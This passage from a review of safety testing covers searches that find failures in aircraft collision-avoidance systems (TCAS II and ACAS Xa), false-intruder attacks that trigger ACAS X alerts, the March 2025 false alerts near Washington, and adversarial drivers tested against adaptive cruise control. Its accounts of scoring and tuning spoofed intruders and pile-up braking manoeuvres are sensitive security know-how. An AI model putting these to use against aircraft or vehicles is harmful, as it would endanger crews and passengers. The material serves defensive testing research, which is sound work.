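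One aircraft had changed its vertical speed just before the first RAs. The alpha-beta tracker in TCAS II lags behind such changes, even when altitude is reported in 25-foot steps, as it was here. ACAS Xa uses a modified Kalman filter, which weights each new report according to how uncertain the current estimate is. This filter has smaller errors and less lag. Lee and colleagues think this may explain why ACAS Xa chose a direction slightly earlier and could keep to it.

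In the last case, a vertical chase, two aircraft on perpendicular courses are descending at different rates. They have crossed in altitude and begun to separate when TCAS II issues RAs that make them cross back. It then reverses those RAs, and the aircraft cross a third time at 43 seconds, when the NMAC occurs. A change in one aircraft's turn rate just before the first RAs probably distorts the estimate of the time to closest approach, which TCAS II uses to project altitudes. If two aircraft descend at rates 1,500 feet a minute apart, a four-second error in that time shifts their projected separation by 100 feet, the vertical threshold for an NMAC. ACAS Xa issues an early "do not descend" and later a "Climb".

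Three of these four failures include a reversal, although every pilot obeyed. Version 7.1 fixed late reversals, but these encounters show that it did not fully remove the opposite problem, reversals that harm complying crews.

Lee and colleagues inferred the causes from the flight paths, so the causes are less certain than the events. A tester could check the explanation of the triple crossing by giving TCAS II the ACAS Xa tracker and replaying the same seeds. If the NMAC still occurred, the rules for direction and reversal would be a more likely cause than the estimate of vertical speed.

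### Failures from alerting later

ACAS Xa usually alerts later than TCAS II. Holland and colleagues show this for two level aircraft meeting head-on near 8,000 feet. TCAS alerts about 26 seconds before they pass if they are within roughly 600 feet vertically. ACAS X alerts over a much smaller range of separations, and it alerts later except when it strengthens an RA. At a separation of 500 feet, which is normal in US airspace when one pilot is keeping clear by eye, TCAS always alerts and ACAS X does not.

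ACAS Xa alerts later than TCAS II because its developers assigned a penalty to alerting, and Lee and colleagues found encounters in which the later alerts lead to an NMAC. In one, an aircraft turns while climbing at more than 4,800 feet a minute towards another in nearly level flight. ACAS Xa issues an RA to level off, but the climbing aircraft cannot do so in time. TCAS II prevents the NMAC by giving both aircraft RAs earlier.

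In another case, two aircraft start out flying apart but turning towards each other, then tighten their turns. ACAS Xa issues advisories to cross in altitude nine seconds before the NMAC. The five-second delay leaves the pilots four seconds to manoeuvre, in which a level aircraft making the standard response can move only about 60 feet vertically. TCAS II again resolves the conflict by alerting earlier. However, Lee and colleagues doubt that real aircraft could reach these starting positions.

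In the remaining published example, TCAS II gives no RA. Two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet a second, and ACAS Xa instructs both to level off. An aircraft at that speed covers 350 feet during the pilot's delay and about 300 more while levelling off, so the two cross in altitude before they are level. ACAS Xa then strengthens its RAs in the same directions, which now bring the aircraft back together. Because TCAS II gives no RA, the baseline run is equivalent to one with no collision-avoidance system, and in that run the aircraft pass safely. The advice from ACAS Xa therefore probably induced this NMAC.

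ACAS Xa acted earlier in at least three of the four TCAS II failures, so timing does not always favour TCAS II. Each search picks out encounters that suit its baseline, so neither set of examples represents how the two systems usually behave.

### Why 39 against 28 is not a ratio of risks

TCAS II failed alone on 39 paths, 39 per cent more than the 28 on which ACAS Xa failed alone. Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that the difference is in the same direction as in random simulations, where ACAS X is safer, but its size is much less informative than its direction.

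Even if the encounters had been drawn at random, 39/28 would not be the ratio of the two systems' risks, because it leaves out the encounters in which both fail. If both had also failed in 1,000 other encounters, TCAS II would have 1,039 NMACs and ACAS Xa 1,028, a difference of about 1 per cent.

The search steers towards failures, so its paths are not a random sample, and the number of failures it finds depends on how hard they are to reach as well as how often they would occur. It also returns ten paths per start, and some of these may be variations on one failure. Counting starts instead of paths gives 22 for one kind of failure and 10 for the other. If the two kinds were equally easy to find, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in twenty.

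A count also gives every path the same weight, although their densities under the encounter model differ enormously.

| System that failed | Encounter | Time of NMAC (seconds) | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAS II | Crossing RA, then reversal | 41 | 6.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| TCAS II | Double horizontal crossing | 50 | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| TCAS II | Triple altitude crossing | 40 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| TCAS II | Vertical chase | 43 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
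| ACAS Xa | Fast vertical convergence, no RA from TCAS II | 40 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| ACAS Xa | Turn during a fast climb | 45 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| ACAS Xa | Turns towards each other | 40 | 4.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |

The highest density for an ACAS Xa failure is about 32,000 times the highest for a TCAS II failure. The densities describe what happened after the start but leave out how likely each starting position was, so this ratio does not show that ACAS Xa is the riskier system. Lee and colleagues consider a turn combined with such a fast climb very rare in real operations.

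### The FAA comparison on large encounter sets

To compare risks, a tester has to run both systems on encounters chosen without regard to which system fails. MIT Lincoln Laboratory did this for the FAA with TCAS II version 7.1 and the ACAS Xa prototype that the differential searches used. Lee and colleagues reproduce the results.

| Measure | Encounters | TCAS II 7.1 | ACAS Xa 0.10.3 | Reduction |
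|---|---|---|---|---|
| NMACs per 10,000 encounters, US encounter model | 5,956,128 | 2.18 | 1.74 | 20% |
| NMACs per 10,000 encounters, SAVAL set | 75,173,906 | 4.36 | 3.63 | 17% |
| NMACs per 10,000 encounters, SA01 set | 100,000 | 411 | 187 | 54% |
| Alerts, counted by aircraft, recorded US encounters | 293,101 | 252,656 | 121,267 | 52% |
| Corrective alerts, level aircraft 500 feet apart | 175,184 | 14,912 | 9,919 | 33% |
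| Altitude crossings, recorded US encounters | 293,101 | 3,196 | 1,582 | 51% |
| Reversals, recorded US encounters | 293,101 | 1,029 | 556 | 46% |

On the US model, the rates correspond to about 1,300 NMACs with TCAS II and 1,040 with ACAS Xa. These rates apply to aircraft already in an encounter, not to flights in general.

The SA01 set focuses on the late-reversal fault behind the Überlingen collision. According to EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), the model that generates the set produces only vertical chases in which the aircraft would meet at almost the same altitude, to test what happens when one crew ignores its RAs or has no collision-avoidance system. TCAS II still fails in about one of every 24 such encounters, even after the version 7.1 repair, and ACAS Xa fails in about one of every 53. The differential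 searches assumed that pilots follow their RAs, so they could not have found these cases.

The 54 per cent reduction therefore applies to a rare and difficult type of encounter. For ordinary US traffic the reduction is 20 per cent, and this figure depends on the prototype and the test conditions. Holland and colleagues had estimated a 59 per cent reduction on the US model with a 2013 prototype.

The fall in alerts may also be overstated, because the recorded encounters come from an FAA programme that monitors TCAS RAs and so probably leave out encounters in which only ACAS Xa would have alerted. EUROCONTROL avoided this bias by selecting radar encounters in which at least one system issued an RA in simulation. In its simulations, which used a slightly later version of ACAS Xa, the number of RAs still fell by about 60 per cent, from 1,624 to 638.

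EUROCONTROL also looked for conditions in which ACAS Xa does worse. It ran both systems on the same encounters and tested whether one failed alone significantly more often than the other. Differential stress testing looks for the same kinds of disagreement, but these encounters were drawn at random, so the number of disagreements of each kind does measure a difference in risk.

Across all altitudes, ACAS Xa lowered the risk by 16 to 24 per cent when pilots obeyed and by about 47 per cent when one pilot did not. But between 5,000 and 13,500 feet, TCAS II was safer when both aircraft were equipped and both crews obeyed. This loss was about a tenth of the overall safety gain. EUROCONTROL traced it mainly to vertical chases in which ACAS Xa told an aircraft to level off on the far side of the other's altitude, leaving too little separation. Detecting the difference took 6.6 million simulated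 encounters in that altitude band, because both systems rarely fail there.

Such comparisons may still make ACAS Xa look slightly safer than it is. *What Matters in the Effectiveness of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems?* (2023), from the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, tested TCAS II and a development version of ACAS Xa with randomly varying sensor errors and pilot responses. Conventional simulations, which use a fixed pilot response and add altimeter errors afterwards, often underestimated NMAC probabilities, and the underestimate was consistently larger for ACAS Xa. Pilots' failure to respond to their RAs affected the risk far more than the choice of system.

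## Searching for false intruders that set off alerts

Lee and colleagues searched for near collisions between simulated aircraft. When the intruder is only a false track, the search looks for alerts instead. In *Understanding Realistic Attacks on Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2020) ran such a search on ACAS X, which uses optimised tables. They did not test the hand-written rules of TCAS II. However, TCAS II units in service gave alerts near Washington in March 2025 about an aircraft that nobody could find. A simulator experiment shows how airline pilots respond to repeated false alerts.

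### A recorded flight and an invented intruder

In each simulation, ownship started on the path of a real flight. Smith and colleagues used 6,000 flights, 1,000 from around each of six airports in Europe and the United States. The recordings date from November and December 2019 and come from the OpenSky Network, a group of volunteers whose receivers collect the positions that aircraft broadcast. The median recording lasted 236 seconds.

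The team ran the official collision-avoidance code, which the ACAS X standard includes as a working program. The TCAS II standard instead gives pseudocode that each manufacturer has to implement. The team's copy passed every compulsory test in the ACAS X standard, so the alerts in this study come from the specified logic. The York team, by contrast, could not rule out an error in its own reconstruction of ACAS Xu.

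The false intruder flew a straight path, and the search could change three settings: how fast the intruder climbed or descended (up to 84 feet per second, a high rate for an airliner), when it crossed ownship's altitude, and which of two fixed encounter layouts was used.

The simulator calculated the intruder's apparent distance and direction from the layout rather than leaving them to the search, because a real source of false data would have little control over them. Smith and colleagues point out that choosing them freely would certainly have produced alerts, but not ones that could happen outside a simulator.

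This search space has only three settings, so it is much smaller than the others. The York team described each ACAS Xu encounter with nine numbers, and adaptive stress testing (AST) chooses a new seed every second. The false intruder cannot turn or level off partway, so the search does not test more complicated false tracks.

### Scoring an alert by its length and severity

The objective function is a weighted sum, which the search tries to make as large as possible:

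C = P + 2T + 5R + 5L + 10V

All five quantities are in seconds:

- P is the time for which the system classes the intruder as nearby traffic
- T is the time with a TA in force
- R is the time with an RA in force
- L is the length of the longest unbroken RA
- V is the time with an RA that demands a vertical rate, such as a climb or a descent

Suppose an intruder counts as nearby for 60 seconds and causes a TA for 20 seconds and an unbroken RA for 25 seconds, and the RA calls for a climb during 20 of those 25 seconds. The score is 60 + 40 + 125 + 125 + 200, or 550. If a brief lapse splits the RA into parts of 15 and 10 seconds, L falls to 15 and the score falls to 500. Without any RA, the intruder would score 100.

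The team set the weights by its own judgement of what matters. An RA that lasts one second is mostly a distraction, while a long one that moves the aircraft can endanger others nearby. The exact values are not based on accident data, and different weights could lead the search to a different intruder. Unlike the reward in AST, the score has no term for likelihood.

The program uses gradient ascent to raise the score. It starts with random settings, simulates the flight, and tries a small change to each setting in turn. Suppose the current path scores 300, a slightly steeper climb scores 310, and a slightly later crossing scores 295. The program then makes the climb steeper and the crossing earlier, and repeats from there with smaller steps.

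This method climbs to a nearby peak in the score, which may not be the highest. When Smith and colleagues mapped the score for individual flights, some had a single peak or plateau and others had several peaks. The program therefore allows a few steps without improvement, in case it is on a plateau, and then restarts from new random settings. They allowed up to 20 iterations per flight, which they judged by inspection to be enough to reach several local peaks.

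The small weights for nearby traffic and TAs probably help the search as well. An intruder that causes no RA can still earn points for being nearby, so the score shows which changes bring the search closer to an RA. AST uses miss distance in the same way until it finds a collision.

### Alerts on 44 per cent of flights

The table counts flights by what the highest-scoring intruder achieved.

| Result | Flights | Share of 6,000 |
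|---|---|---|
| At least one second of a TA | 3,264 | 54.4% |
| At least one second of an RA | 2,640 | 44.0% |
| An RA that demanded a vertical rate other than zero | 2,243 | 37.4% |

A flight counted if it triggered a resolution advisory (RA) for even one second, but most RAs lasted much longer. The longest unbroken RA in each flight had a median length of 25 seconds, not far from the 33-second average EUROCONTROL has found for RAs in real traffic.

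The 44 per cent measures how often this search triggered an RA in this sample of flights. Before the simulations, Smith and colleagues used the system's surveillance rules to predict which flights a false intruder could most easily affect. Of the 2,456 flights in that group, 1,939 (79 per cent) had an RA. They compare this with the 44 per cent for all flights and call the group almost twice as vulnerable, but the 44 per cent includes the group itself. Among the other 3,544 flights, only 701 (20 per cent) had an RA. The group's rate was therefore about four times that of the other flights, which supports the team's prediction more strongly than their own comparison does.

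It also means the overall rate depends heavily on the mix of flights. The rates at the six airports ranged from 19 to 63 per cent, and the airport with the lowest rate had the fewest flights that even partly met the conditions for the exposed group. A different choice of airports could have made the overall rate much higher or lower.

Smith and colleagues summarise the effect as an average deviation of 590 feet from the aircraft's original path. In their detailed results, the median largest deviation was 579 feet for descending aircraft, 584 for level ones and 901 for climbing ones. Simple arithmetic gives similar values. An aircraft that climbs at 1,500 feet a minute for 25 seconds gains 625 feet. One that levels off for 25 seconds instead of climbing at 2,000 feet a minute ends up 833 feet below its planned path.

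The paper's split between climbing, level and descending flights may be unreliable. Its figures for descending flights at the six airports add up to 3,121, but it gives the total as 2,763. Its counts of TAs and RAs do add up.

The deviations may also be slightly too large. The simulated aircraft obeys each RA immediately, whereas the standard pilot model allows five seconds for the first response. With that delay, the level aircraft in the example would gain about 500 feet in the same 25 seconds. This is still well over the 300 feet at which controllers would normally treat a departure from an assigned altitude as an incident.

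The danger of such a deviation depends on nearby traffic, which the simulations left out. Smith and colleagues give the example of a holding stack, where aircraft circle 1,000 feet apart vertically while they wait to land. A deviation of 590 feet towards a neighbour leaves 410 feet between them. That is far from a near mid-air collision (NMAC), but it is inside the 600-foot vertical threshold that TCAS II uses for RAs at most altitudes below 20,000 feet. One false alert could therefore set off genuine ones, though the team considers a collision unlikely.

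### Two missing comparisons

Smith and colleagues do not compare gradient ascent with random search. They call the 44 per cent the success rate of "random attacks", but only the flights were chosen at random, and the program tuned an intruder for each one. Because the search had three settings to tune and often restarted at random, random trials might have found many of the same alerts. In the York team's first test of its ACAS Xu copy, random search found the same weakness as the guided methods. Running random intruders on the same flights, with the same number of simulations, would show how much gradient ascent adds.

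The limit of 20 iterations also weakens the negative results, since it may have been too low to find an RA on some of the other 3,360 flights.

The other missing comparison is with TCAS II. Smith and colleagues argue that both systems depend on similar surveillance and on tau, so the same kinds of flight should be vulnerable under both. That is plausible, but a tester can often work out by hand whether a straight path will cross TCAS II's fixed thresholds, whereas the output of the ACAS X table is hard to predict without running the code.

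False intruders might well trigger alerts more easily in TCAS II. In EUROCONTROL's simulations, it gave more than twice as many RAs as ACAS Xa on the same encounters, and a system that alerts more readily to real aircraft will probably do the same for false ones. Only a test with the TCAS II rules could show how large the difference is, so the 44 per cent figure should not be used as an estimate for TCAS II.

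### Correct advice about an aircraft that is not there

On all 2,640 flights with an RA, the logic did what its standard specifies. It received the track of an aircraft closing on ownship and advised the pilots to avoid that aircraft. The code had passed its required tests, and nothing in the study suggests an error in the cost table.

Whether these alerts count as failures depends on the written requirement, as it did for the Washington collision of January 2025. If the system must give an RA when a tracked aircraft is on a collision course, it met the requirement every time. If it must give no RA when no aircraft is near, it failed 2,640 times, but better advisory logic could not have prevented these failures. A convincing false track gives the logic the same input as a real aircraft on the same path, so any change to the table that suppresses the alert for the false track also suppresses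 it for the real aircraft.

This failure differs from the others in the search studies. Engineers could fix the reversal rule in TCAS II by rewriting it, but fixing this failure requires changing how the system checks its data, and Smith and colleagues see difficulties with each option.

Cryptographic checks on every message would need new equipment, standards and certification. They could also be dangerous, because a unit that ignores every aircraft whose identity it cannot confirm will sometimes ignore a real one.

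A cheaper option is to look for tracks that behave oddly, such as by jumping in position or climbing faster than an aircraft can. Smith and colleagues advise against deleting these tracks, because they may still belong to real aircraft. They suggest showing the crew a warning alongside the alert instead. But pilots are trained to obey an RA so that they don't have to decide within seconds whether to trust it, and a warning that the RA may be false would force them to make that decision.

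The search also has a defensive use. The team suggests averaging the score over many flights to find where monitoring for false signals would be most worthwhile.

### How pilots respond when false alerts keep coming

The simulated aircraft in the search obeyed every RA, but real crews can switch the system to a lower setting. In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) asked 30 pilots with current or recent Airbus A320 qualifications to fly a half-hour route in a flight simulator while false intruders repeatedly set off its TCAS. The team planned the same ten false alerts for every flight and made the intruders invisible from the cockpit.

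The experiment tests how pilots respond more than it tests the logic, because the team chose the false intruders by hand and did not search for the worst ones. Pilots could leave TCAS in its full mode, switch it to traffic advisories only, or put it on standby, which stops it from tracking other aircraft. The table shows each pilot's TCAS mode at the end of the flight and what else the pilot did.

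| Final mode | Continued on route | Made extra avoidance manoeuvres | Returned to departure airport | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full (TAs and RAs) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| TAs only | 10 | 3 | 2 | 15 |
| Standby | 8 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

By the study's count, 26 of the 30 pilots switched the system to TAs only, and 11 of them went on to standby. Two of those 11 apparently went straight from full mode to standby, one after three RAs and the other after six. Pilots received an average of 4.5 RAs before turning RAs off, and those who then chose standby did so after an average of 2.8 more TAs.

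Three of the four pilots who stayed in full mode also suspected that the alerts were false. They kept following the RAs because they thought it riskier to go without them. The fourth did not know that a TA-only mode was available.

Smith and colleagues regard the TA-only mode as a fair compromise, because the crew keeps the traffic display and the TAs. However, the crew will get no RA if a real intruder appears. The experiment did not include a real conflict after the false ones, so it did not measure how often pilots who had turned the system down would have missed one. Of the pilots, 28 thought the alerts had made the flight less safe, and 22 said they would not trust TCAS later in the same flight.

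All 30 pilots said they would act the same way in a real aircraft, but several features of the experiment may have made them quicker to dismiss the alerts. They knew the study was about cyberattacks, though not which systems would be affected or when. Each flew without a second pilot, while the experimenter performed some of the duties of a co-pilot and a controller. They also received ten alerts in half an hour without ever seeing another aircraft, which is an unusually strong sign that something is wrong with the equipment.

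Even so, the result shows a weakness in the score used for ACAS X. These pilots gave up on RAs after several separate alerts, but the score rewards time in an alert and favours one long RA over several short ones. A search for the false tracks most likely to make crews turn the system off would have to count alerts and model the pilot's patience.

### The false alerts near Washington in March 2025

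On 1 March 2025, a month after the fatal collision near Reagan National Airport, crews approaching the same airport began to receive alerts about an aircraft that was not there. *Unknown Target* (Longo, Ratto and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the events from recordings of radio calls and the messages that an aircraft broadcasts during an RA. Over about three hours, ten aircraft reported alerts. Eight of them had RAs, and three broke off their approaches.

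*DC False Alerts* (Shieff, 2025) reports that six of the incidents happened within eleven minutes of each other. All the crews followed the avoidance procedures, and no aircraft came too close to another.

No airline had ACAS Xa in service, so these alerts came from TCAS II's rule-based logic. They show that false data can mislead TCAS II in ordinary operation, which the Oxford search does not show. They can't be used to calculate a find rate, because nobody knows how many aircraft passed through the same area under the same conditions without an alert.

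The eight aircraft that received RAs broadcast 110 messages about the intruder. All but four of the messages gave it the same altitude, and the median distance was 0.2 nautical miles, or about 370 metres. It appeared to be above them, so TCAS issued descend advisories to crews already low on their approach. No pilot saw another aircraft, and none appeared on the controllers' radar.

Longo and colleagues rule out the simpler explanations. A fault in the equipment is unlikely, because aircraft from two manufacturers, built between 2004 and 2021, all showed the same behaviour. A real aircraft 370 metres away should have been easy to see, since at least two of the flights had clearance for a visual approach that requires three miles of visibility. A stationary object does not fit either, because the distances reported from different positions do not all lead back to one point. The researchers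 conclude that a transmitter on the ground probably produced a false aircraft that seemed to move along with each flight.

Longo and colleagues go further and write that a live cyberattack on TCAS has already occurred. Their evidence does not establish this, because it concerns how the false tracks arose, and a device that produced them by accident would leave the same traces as one set up by an attacker. They concede that a transmitter on the ground also fits the official suspicion of a counter-drone system. Aireon, a company that tracks aircraft by satellite, did an independent analysis and also found that the data could not settle the matter.

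Officials' statements point to interference by another part of the government. At a hearing in late March, Senator Ted Cruz said that the Secret Service and the Navy had caused the alerts by improperly testing counter-drone technology in a radio band that TCAS uses, although the FAA had warned them against it. The FAA's acting head, Chris Rocheleau, said this was correct when asked, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Republicans Raise Concerns Over Aviation Safety Breakdowns*. The aviation magazine FLYING reported that the Secret Service denied it and said it had tested no drone systems in the capital region on 1 March.

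According to a 14 April letter from the House Transportation Committee Democrats (2025), based on FAA briefings, the FAA analysed the radio signals and traced the false alerts to a Secret Service counter-drone system at a nearby Defense Department site. The FAA had approved the system on certain conditions, but found that the Secret Service had violated them and had not told the FAA that the system was on. The letter reports ten RAs in the first week of March, so it may include alerts that the reconstruction of 1 March leaves out.

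The FAA's signal analysis and its acting head's confirmation both point to a government system, so a deliberate attack on TCAS is the less likely explanation. The Secret Service's denial may be compatible with the FAA's finding, because it concerns testing, and the agency could have switched the system on for another reason. The letter includes a direct question about whether the system was being tested or was responding to a suspected drone. By then, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the Secret Service, had told congressional staff that it was investigating. When Longo and colleagues wrote their paper, neither the FAA nor the NTSB had published an explanation.

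## Hostile drivers against collision avoidance in cars

Unlike the false aircraft near Washington, a hostile driver's car can hit someone, and a search that controls the car can force collisions that no automated system could avoid. The studies below all tested road vehicles, not TCAS II or ACAS X, and differ mainly in how they deal with these unavoidable collisions.

### An adversary that learned to ram

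In an early example, *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Framework for Benchmarking Collision Avoidance Mechanisms in Autonomous Vehicles* (Behzadan and Munir, 2018) compared two driving programs by training an adversary against each. One had learned to drive by reinforcement learning. The other, a bot called Olethros, uses model-predictive control, which repeatedly plans a short way ahead with a model of the car's motion.

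The tests took place on an urban road in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, with three other computer-driven cars. The adversary drove one car and received this reward at every step:

R = 200 × η − d

Here η is 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise, and d is the distance between the adversary and ownship. Behzadan and Munir report averages over 100 runs.

| Measure | Model-predictive driver | Learned driver |
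|---|---|---|
| Training episodes the adversary needed | 470 | 890 |
| Simulated time to collision (seconds) | 22.44 | 51.31 |
| Adversary's total reward | 13,900 | 15,400 |
| Damage recorded by the simulator | 44.7% | 46.4% |

They conclude that the learned driver resists direct collisions better, because the adversary took more than twice as long to hit it. But they also treat a high total reward for the adversary as a sign of weaker robustness, and the adversary's total was higher against the learned driver. The totals are also oddly large. One step gives a reward of at most 200, so a total of 13,900 requires at least 70 steps in collision. If the published formula is complete, the adversary got its reward by staying in contact with the other car.

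None of these measures shows whether a better driver could have escaped. The adversary earns the same reward of 200 for ramming a car that cannot escape as for exploiting a fault in its braking. The experiment also tests only one program of each kind on one track, so it cannot show whether learned or engineered collision avoidance is safer in general.

Behzadan and Munir describe but do not test a subtler goal, in which the adversary makes ownship collide with a third vehicle and stays out of the crash. Searching for such collisions needs a more exact objective function.

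### Turning a requirement into a number

*D4+* (Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues, 2025) states such an objective in metric temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. In this language, "always" means that a condition holds at every moment, and "eventually" means at some moment. Either can be limited to a period, such as the next ten seconds.

A program can check a simulated run against a statement of this kind and calculate the run's robustness, which measures how far the run was from breaking the requirement. For "always stay at least 5 metres apart", robustness is the smallest distance during the run minus 5. If the distances are 12, 8, 6 and 4 metres, the robustness is 4 − 5 = −1. A negative value means the run broke the requirement, and a positive value means the run met it.

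Robustness can guide an optimiser even before it finds a violation. Suppose the intruder brakes gently and the distances are 12, 10, 9 and 9 metres, for a robustness of 4. When it brakes harder, they are 12, 9, 7 and 6 metres, for a robustness of 1. Both runs meet the requirement, so a pass-or-fail test would not distinguish them. The lower robustness shows that harder braking brought the run closer to a violation, so the optimiser tries braking harder still and may reach the run that scores −1.

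Longer requirements follow the same pattern. "Eventually" takes the largest value over time, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "or" takes the larger, and "not" reverses the sign.

### A malicious driver ahead of adaptive cruise control

Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues tested a hand-written form of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a chosen distance behind the one in front. When the car ahead is close, the controller calculates its acceleration as

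a = K₁ × (gap − desired gap) + K₂ × (speed of car ahead − own speed)

where K₁ and K₂ are constants that the designer tunes. When the road ahead is clear, a separate rule holds a target speed. Neither rule involves learning.

The team placed four cars in a line on a straight highway in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The intruder was the first car, and the three behind it used the controller. The team assumed that heavy traffic ruled out lane changes, so the search controlled only the intruder's accelerator and brake.

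The attacker has two aims: eventually, two of the following cars must come closer together than a set safe distance, and the intruder must always stay further than that from the car behind it. The robustness of the whole statement is the smaller of two numbers:

- the safe distance minus the smallest gap between any two following cars
- the smallest gap behind the intruder minus the safe distance

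The statement describes the attacker's goal, so a positive score now means a successful attack, and the optimiser searches for higher scores. The runs in this table are invented and use a safe distance of 1 metre.

| Intruder's braking | Smallest gap between followers (metres) | Smallest gap behind intruder (metres) | The two numbers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 3 | 6 | −2 and 5 | −2 |
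| Hard | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 and 3 | 0.5 |
| Hardest | 0 | 0 | 1 and −1 | −1 |

The hardest braking causes the worst pile-up but scores below the second run, because the intruder is in it.

In the first experiments, the intruder followed one of two fixed patterns, and the optimiser tuned three or six settings. In later experiments, the intruder could choose any level of braking or acceleration every six seconds, with a smooth curve between choices. Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues compared two optimisers. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the intruder's commands and uses it to pick the next run. The cross-entropy method draws a batch of samples, keeps the best-scoring ones, and adjusts the sampling so that the next batch resembles them (Litton, Drusinsky and Michael, 2024, *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems*). Each optimiser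 had 100 runs for each combination of settings.

| Successful attacks | Bayesian optimisation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent fixed pattern | 246 | 185 |
| Intermittent fixed pattern | 178 | 169 |
| Free choice, cars starting from rest | 1,594 | 369 |
| Free choice, cars at steady speed | 1,840 | 869 |

The fixed and free attacks are not directly comparable because the free ones covered more settings, with desired gaps from 3 to 15 metres and target speeds of 20, 25 and 30 metres per second. If the team tested every whole number of metres in that range, each of the four free-choice totals comes from 3,900 runs, and the four success rates range from 9 to 47 per cent.

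When its choice of manoeuvres was unrestricted, the optimiser found some that the team had not thought of. When the cars started from rest, the intruder typically braked fully at once, accelerated fully at about six seconds, and braked fully again at about twelve. The acceleration opened a gap behind the intruder and led the other cars to speed up, so they were moving fast and close together when it braked again. When the cars were already travelling at a steady speed, the intruder first pulled ahead, then braked hard, and repeated the cycle if no crash followed.

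Most of the crashes from the fixed patterns were mild. The speed difference at impact averaged 6 to 9 kilometres an hour, though the highest was 25.

The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of which gaps are safe, because the objective counts a run as a failed attack when a car hits the intruder. With a desired gap of 2 metres, all 100 runs of the persistent pattern under Bayesian optimisation ended this way. At 5 metres, only 9 did. A designer who looked only at successful attacks could conclude that 2 metres was safer than 5.

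Free attacks succeeded most often at gaps of 7 to 9 metres and least often at 11 metres or more, so the team suggests a gap of at least 11 metres as a defence. That is still very close, since a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 11 metres in 0.55 seconds, and drivers are commonly taught to leave about two seconds. The team did not test how a careful driver would do in the same position, so the results cannot separate a weakness in the control rule from the danger of following so closely.

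The team acknowledges that a malicious driver could attack human drivers in the same way. But people react unpredictably, and one of them might well hit the attacker. A manoeuvre that works on one automated car, however, should work on every car with the same software.

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) kept the same attacker's objective but also let the intruder steer. The study tested adaptive cruise control combined with a rule-based method for changing lanes. In a single lane, the cross-entropy method found about 528 successful attacks per 1,000 samples and reinforcement learning found about 104. On a multi-lane highway, reinforcement learning found more, with 155 against 118. However, its simulations took 7.2 seconds each, compared with 2.2 for cross-entropy, so cross-entropy found about two and a half times as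 many attacks for the same simulation time.

### Where robustness misleads

Robustness depends only on the worst moment of a run. A run with distances of 12, 8, 6 and 4 metres between the cars scores −1 under the 5-metre requirement, and so does a run in which the cars stay 4 metres apart throughout.

Distance can also be a bad measure of danger. Two cars travelling at the same speed 6 metres apart have a robustness of 1. Two cars 30 metres apart and closing at 30 metres per second are one second from impact, but their robustness is 25. Until the collision happens, an optimiser that uses only distance will rank the harmless run as closer to failure.

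Song, Ozmen and colleagues base most of their scores in *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles* on time to collision, the road equivalent of tau. They tested openpilot, a driver-assistance system, and Autoware, a more fully automated one. Both combine learned perception with planning software.

They found that a search guided by robustness alone can make the intruder sabotage itself or drive in an obviously malicious way. Their search therefore rejects any command that breaks one of seven constraints. For example, the intruder must obey signals, keep a safe distance, and use no more than 60 per cent of full braking, throttle or steering. Under these constraints, they found 341 violations of safety requirements in 7,000 tests. In one, the intruder braked in front of openpilot, then sped up and turned right. Because the intruder had blocked the camera's view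 for about a second, openpilot missed the curve and drove into a wall.

Guiding the search by robustness helped, though perhaps less than Song and colleagues suggest. They report that an unguided search found 3.5 times fewer violations, based on a success rate of 1.4 per cent, but they also give its count as 16 in 700 tests, which is 2.3 per cent. The guided search found 179 in 3,500 tests of the same kind, or 5.1 per cent, so by these counts it found violations only about twice as often. Guidance is also slow, because the program tries many commands and rewinds the simulation after each one. A guided test of openpilot took about 251 seconds and an unguided one about 12, so in the same time an unguided search could have run some 20 times as many tests and probably found more violations.

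### Deciding who is to blame

The question "'Never crash' unless what?", from a Toyota Research Institute of North America slide, sums up the difficulty. Adaptive stress testing discourages absurd manoeuvres by scoring their likelihood, but even a likely manoeuvre can leave the car under test unable to avoid a crash.

Testers need to know whether the car under test did what they can reasonably require of it, and legal blame does not settle that. A driver who brakes to cause a pile-up is plainly at fault, but the cruise control in the car behind may also have a weakness worth fixing.

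One way is to write that requirement as rules for ownship alone. *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2020) uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which calculates safe distances from the cars' speeds and assumed braking. When the distances become unsafe, ownship may not accelerate beyond a limit during its reaction time and must then brake at or above a minimum rate. If it does so and a crash still happens, it is not at fault under the rules.

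The tests simulated an automated car with cameras, radar and lidar on a three-lane highway with two other cars. An optimiser searched for violations of a simple distance requirement by minimising its robustness, and found them in 980 of 1,000 tests. In 406 of those 980 (41 per cent), the automated car had obeyed the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rules throughout. A developer who counted all 980 as faults would have spent much time on encounters in which the car followed those rules.

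This problem also arose in random tests, so the optimiser did not cause it. Of 1,000 random tests, 594 broke the distance requirement, and ownship had obeyed RSS in 384 of those (65 per cent). A score that is closer to what the tester wants to find can also be harder to search. Searching directly for RSS violations found them in only 58 of 350 tests (17 per cent), compared with 23 per cent of the random tests and 59 per cent of those that minimised distance.

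Whether the car is at fault also depends on the values used in the rules. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assumed a reaction time of half a second and minimum braking of 4 metres per second squared, values they chose for demonstration. A stricter braking rule would have made the car responsible for more of the 406.

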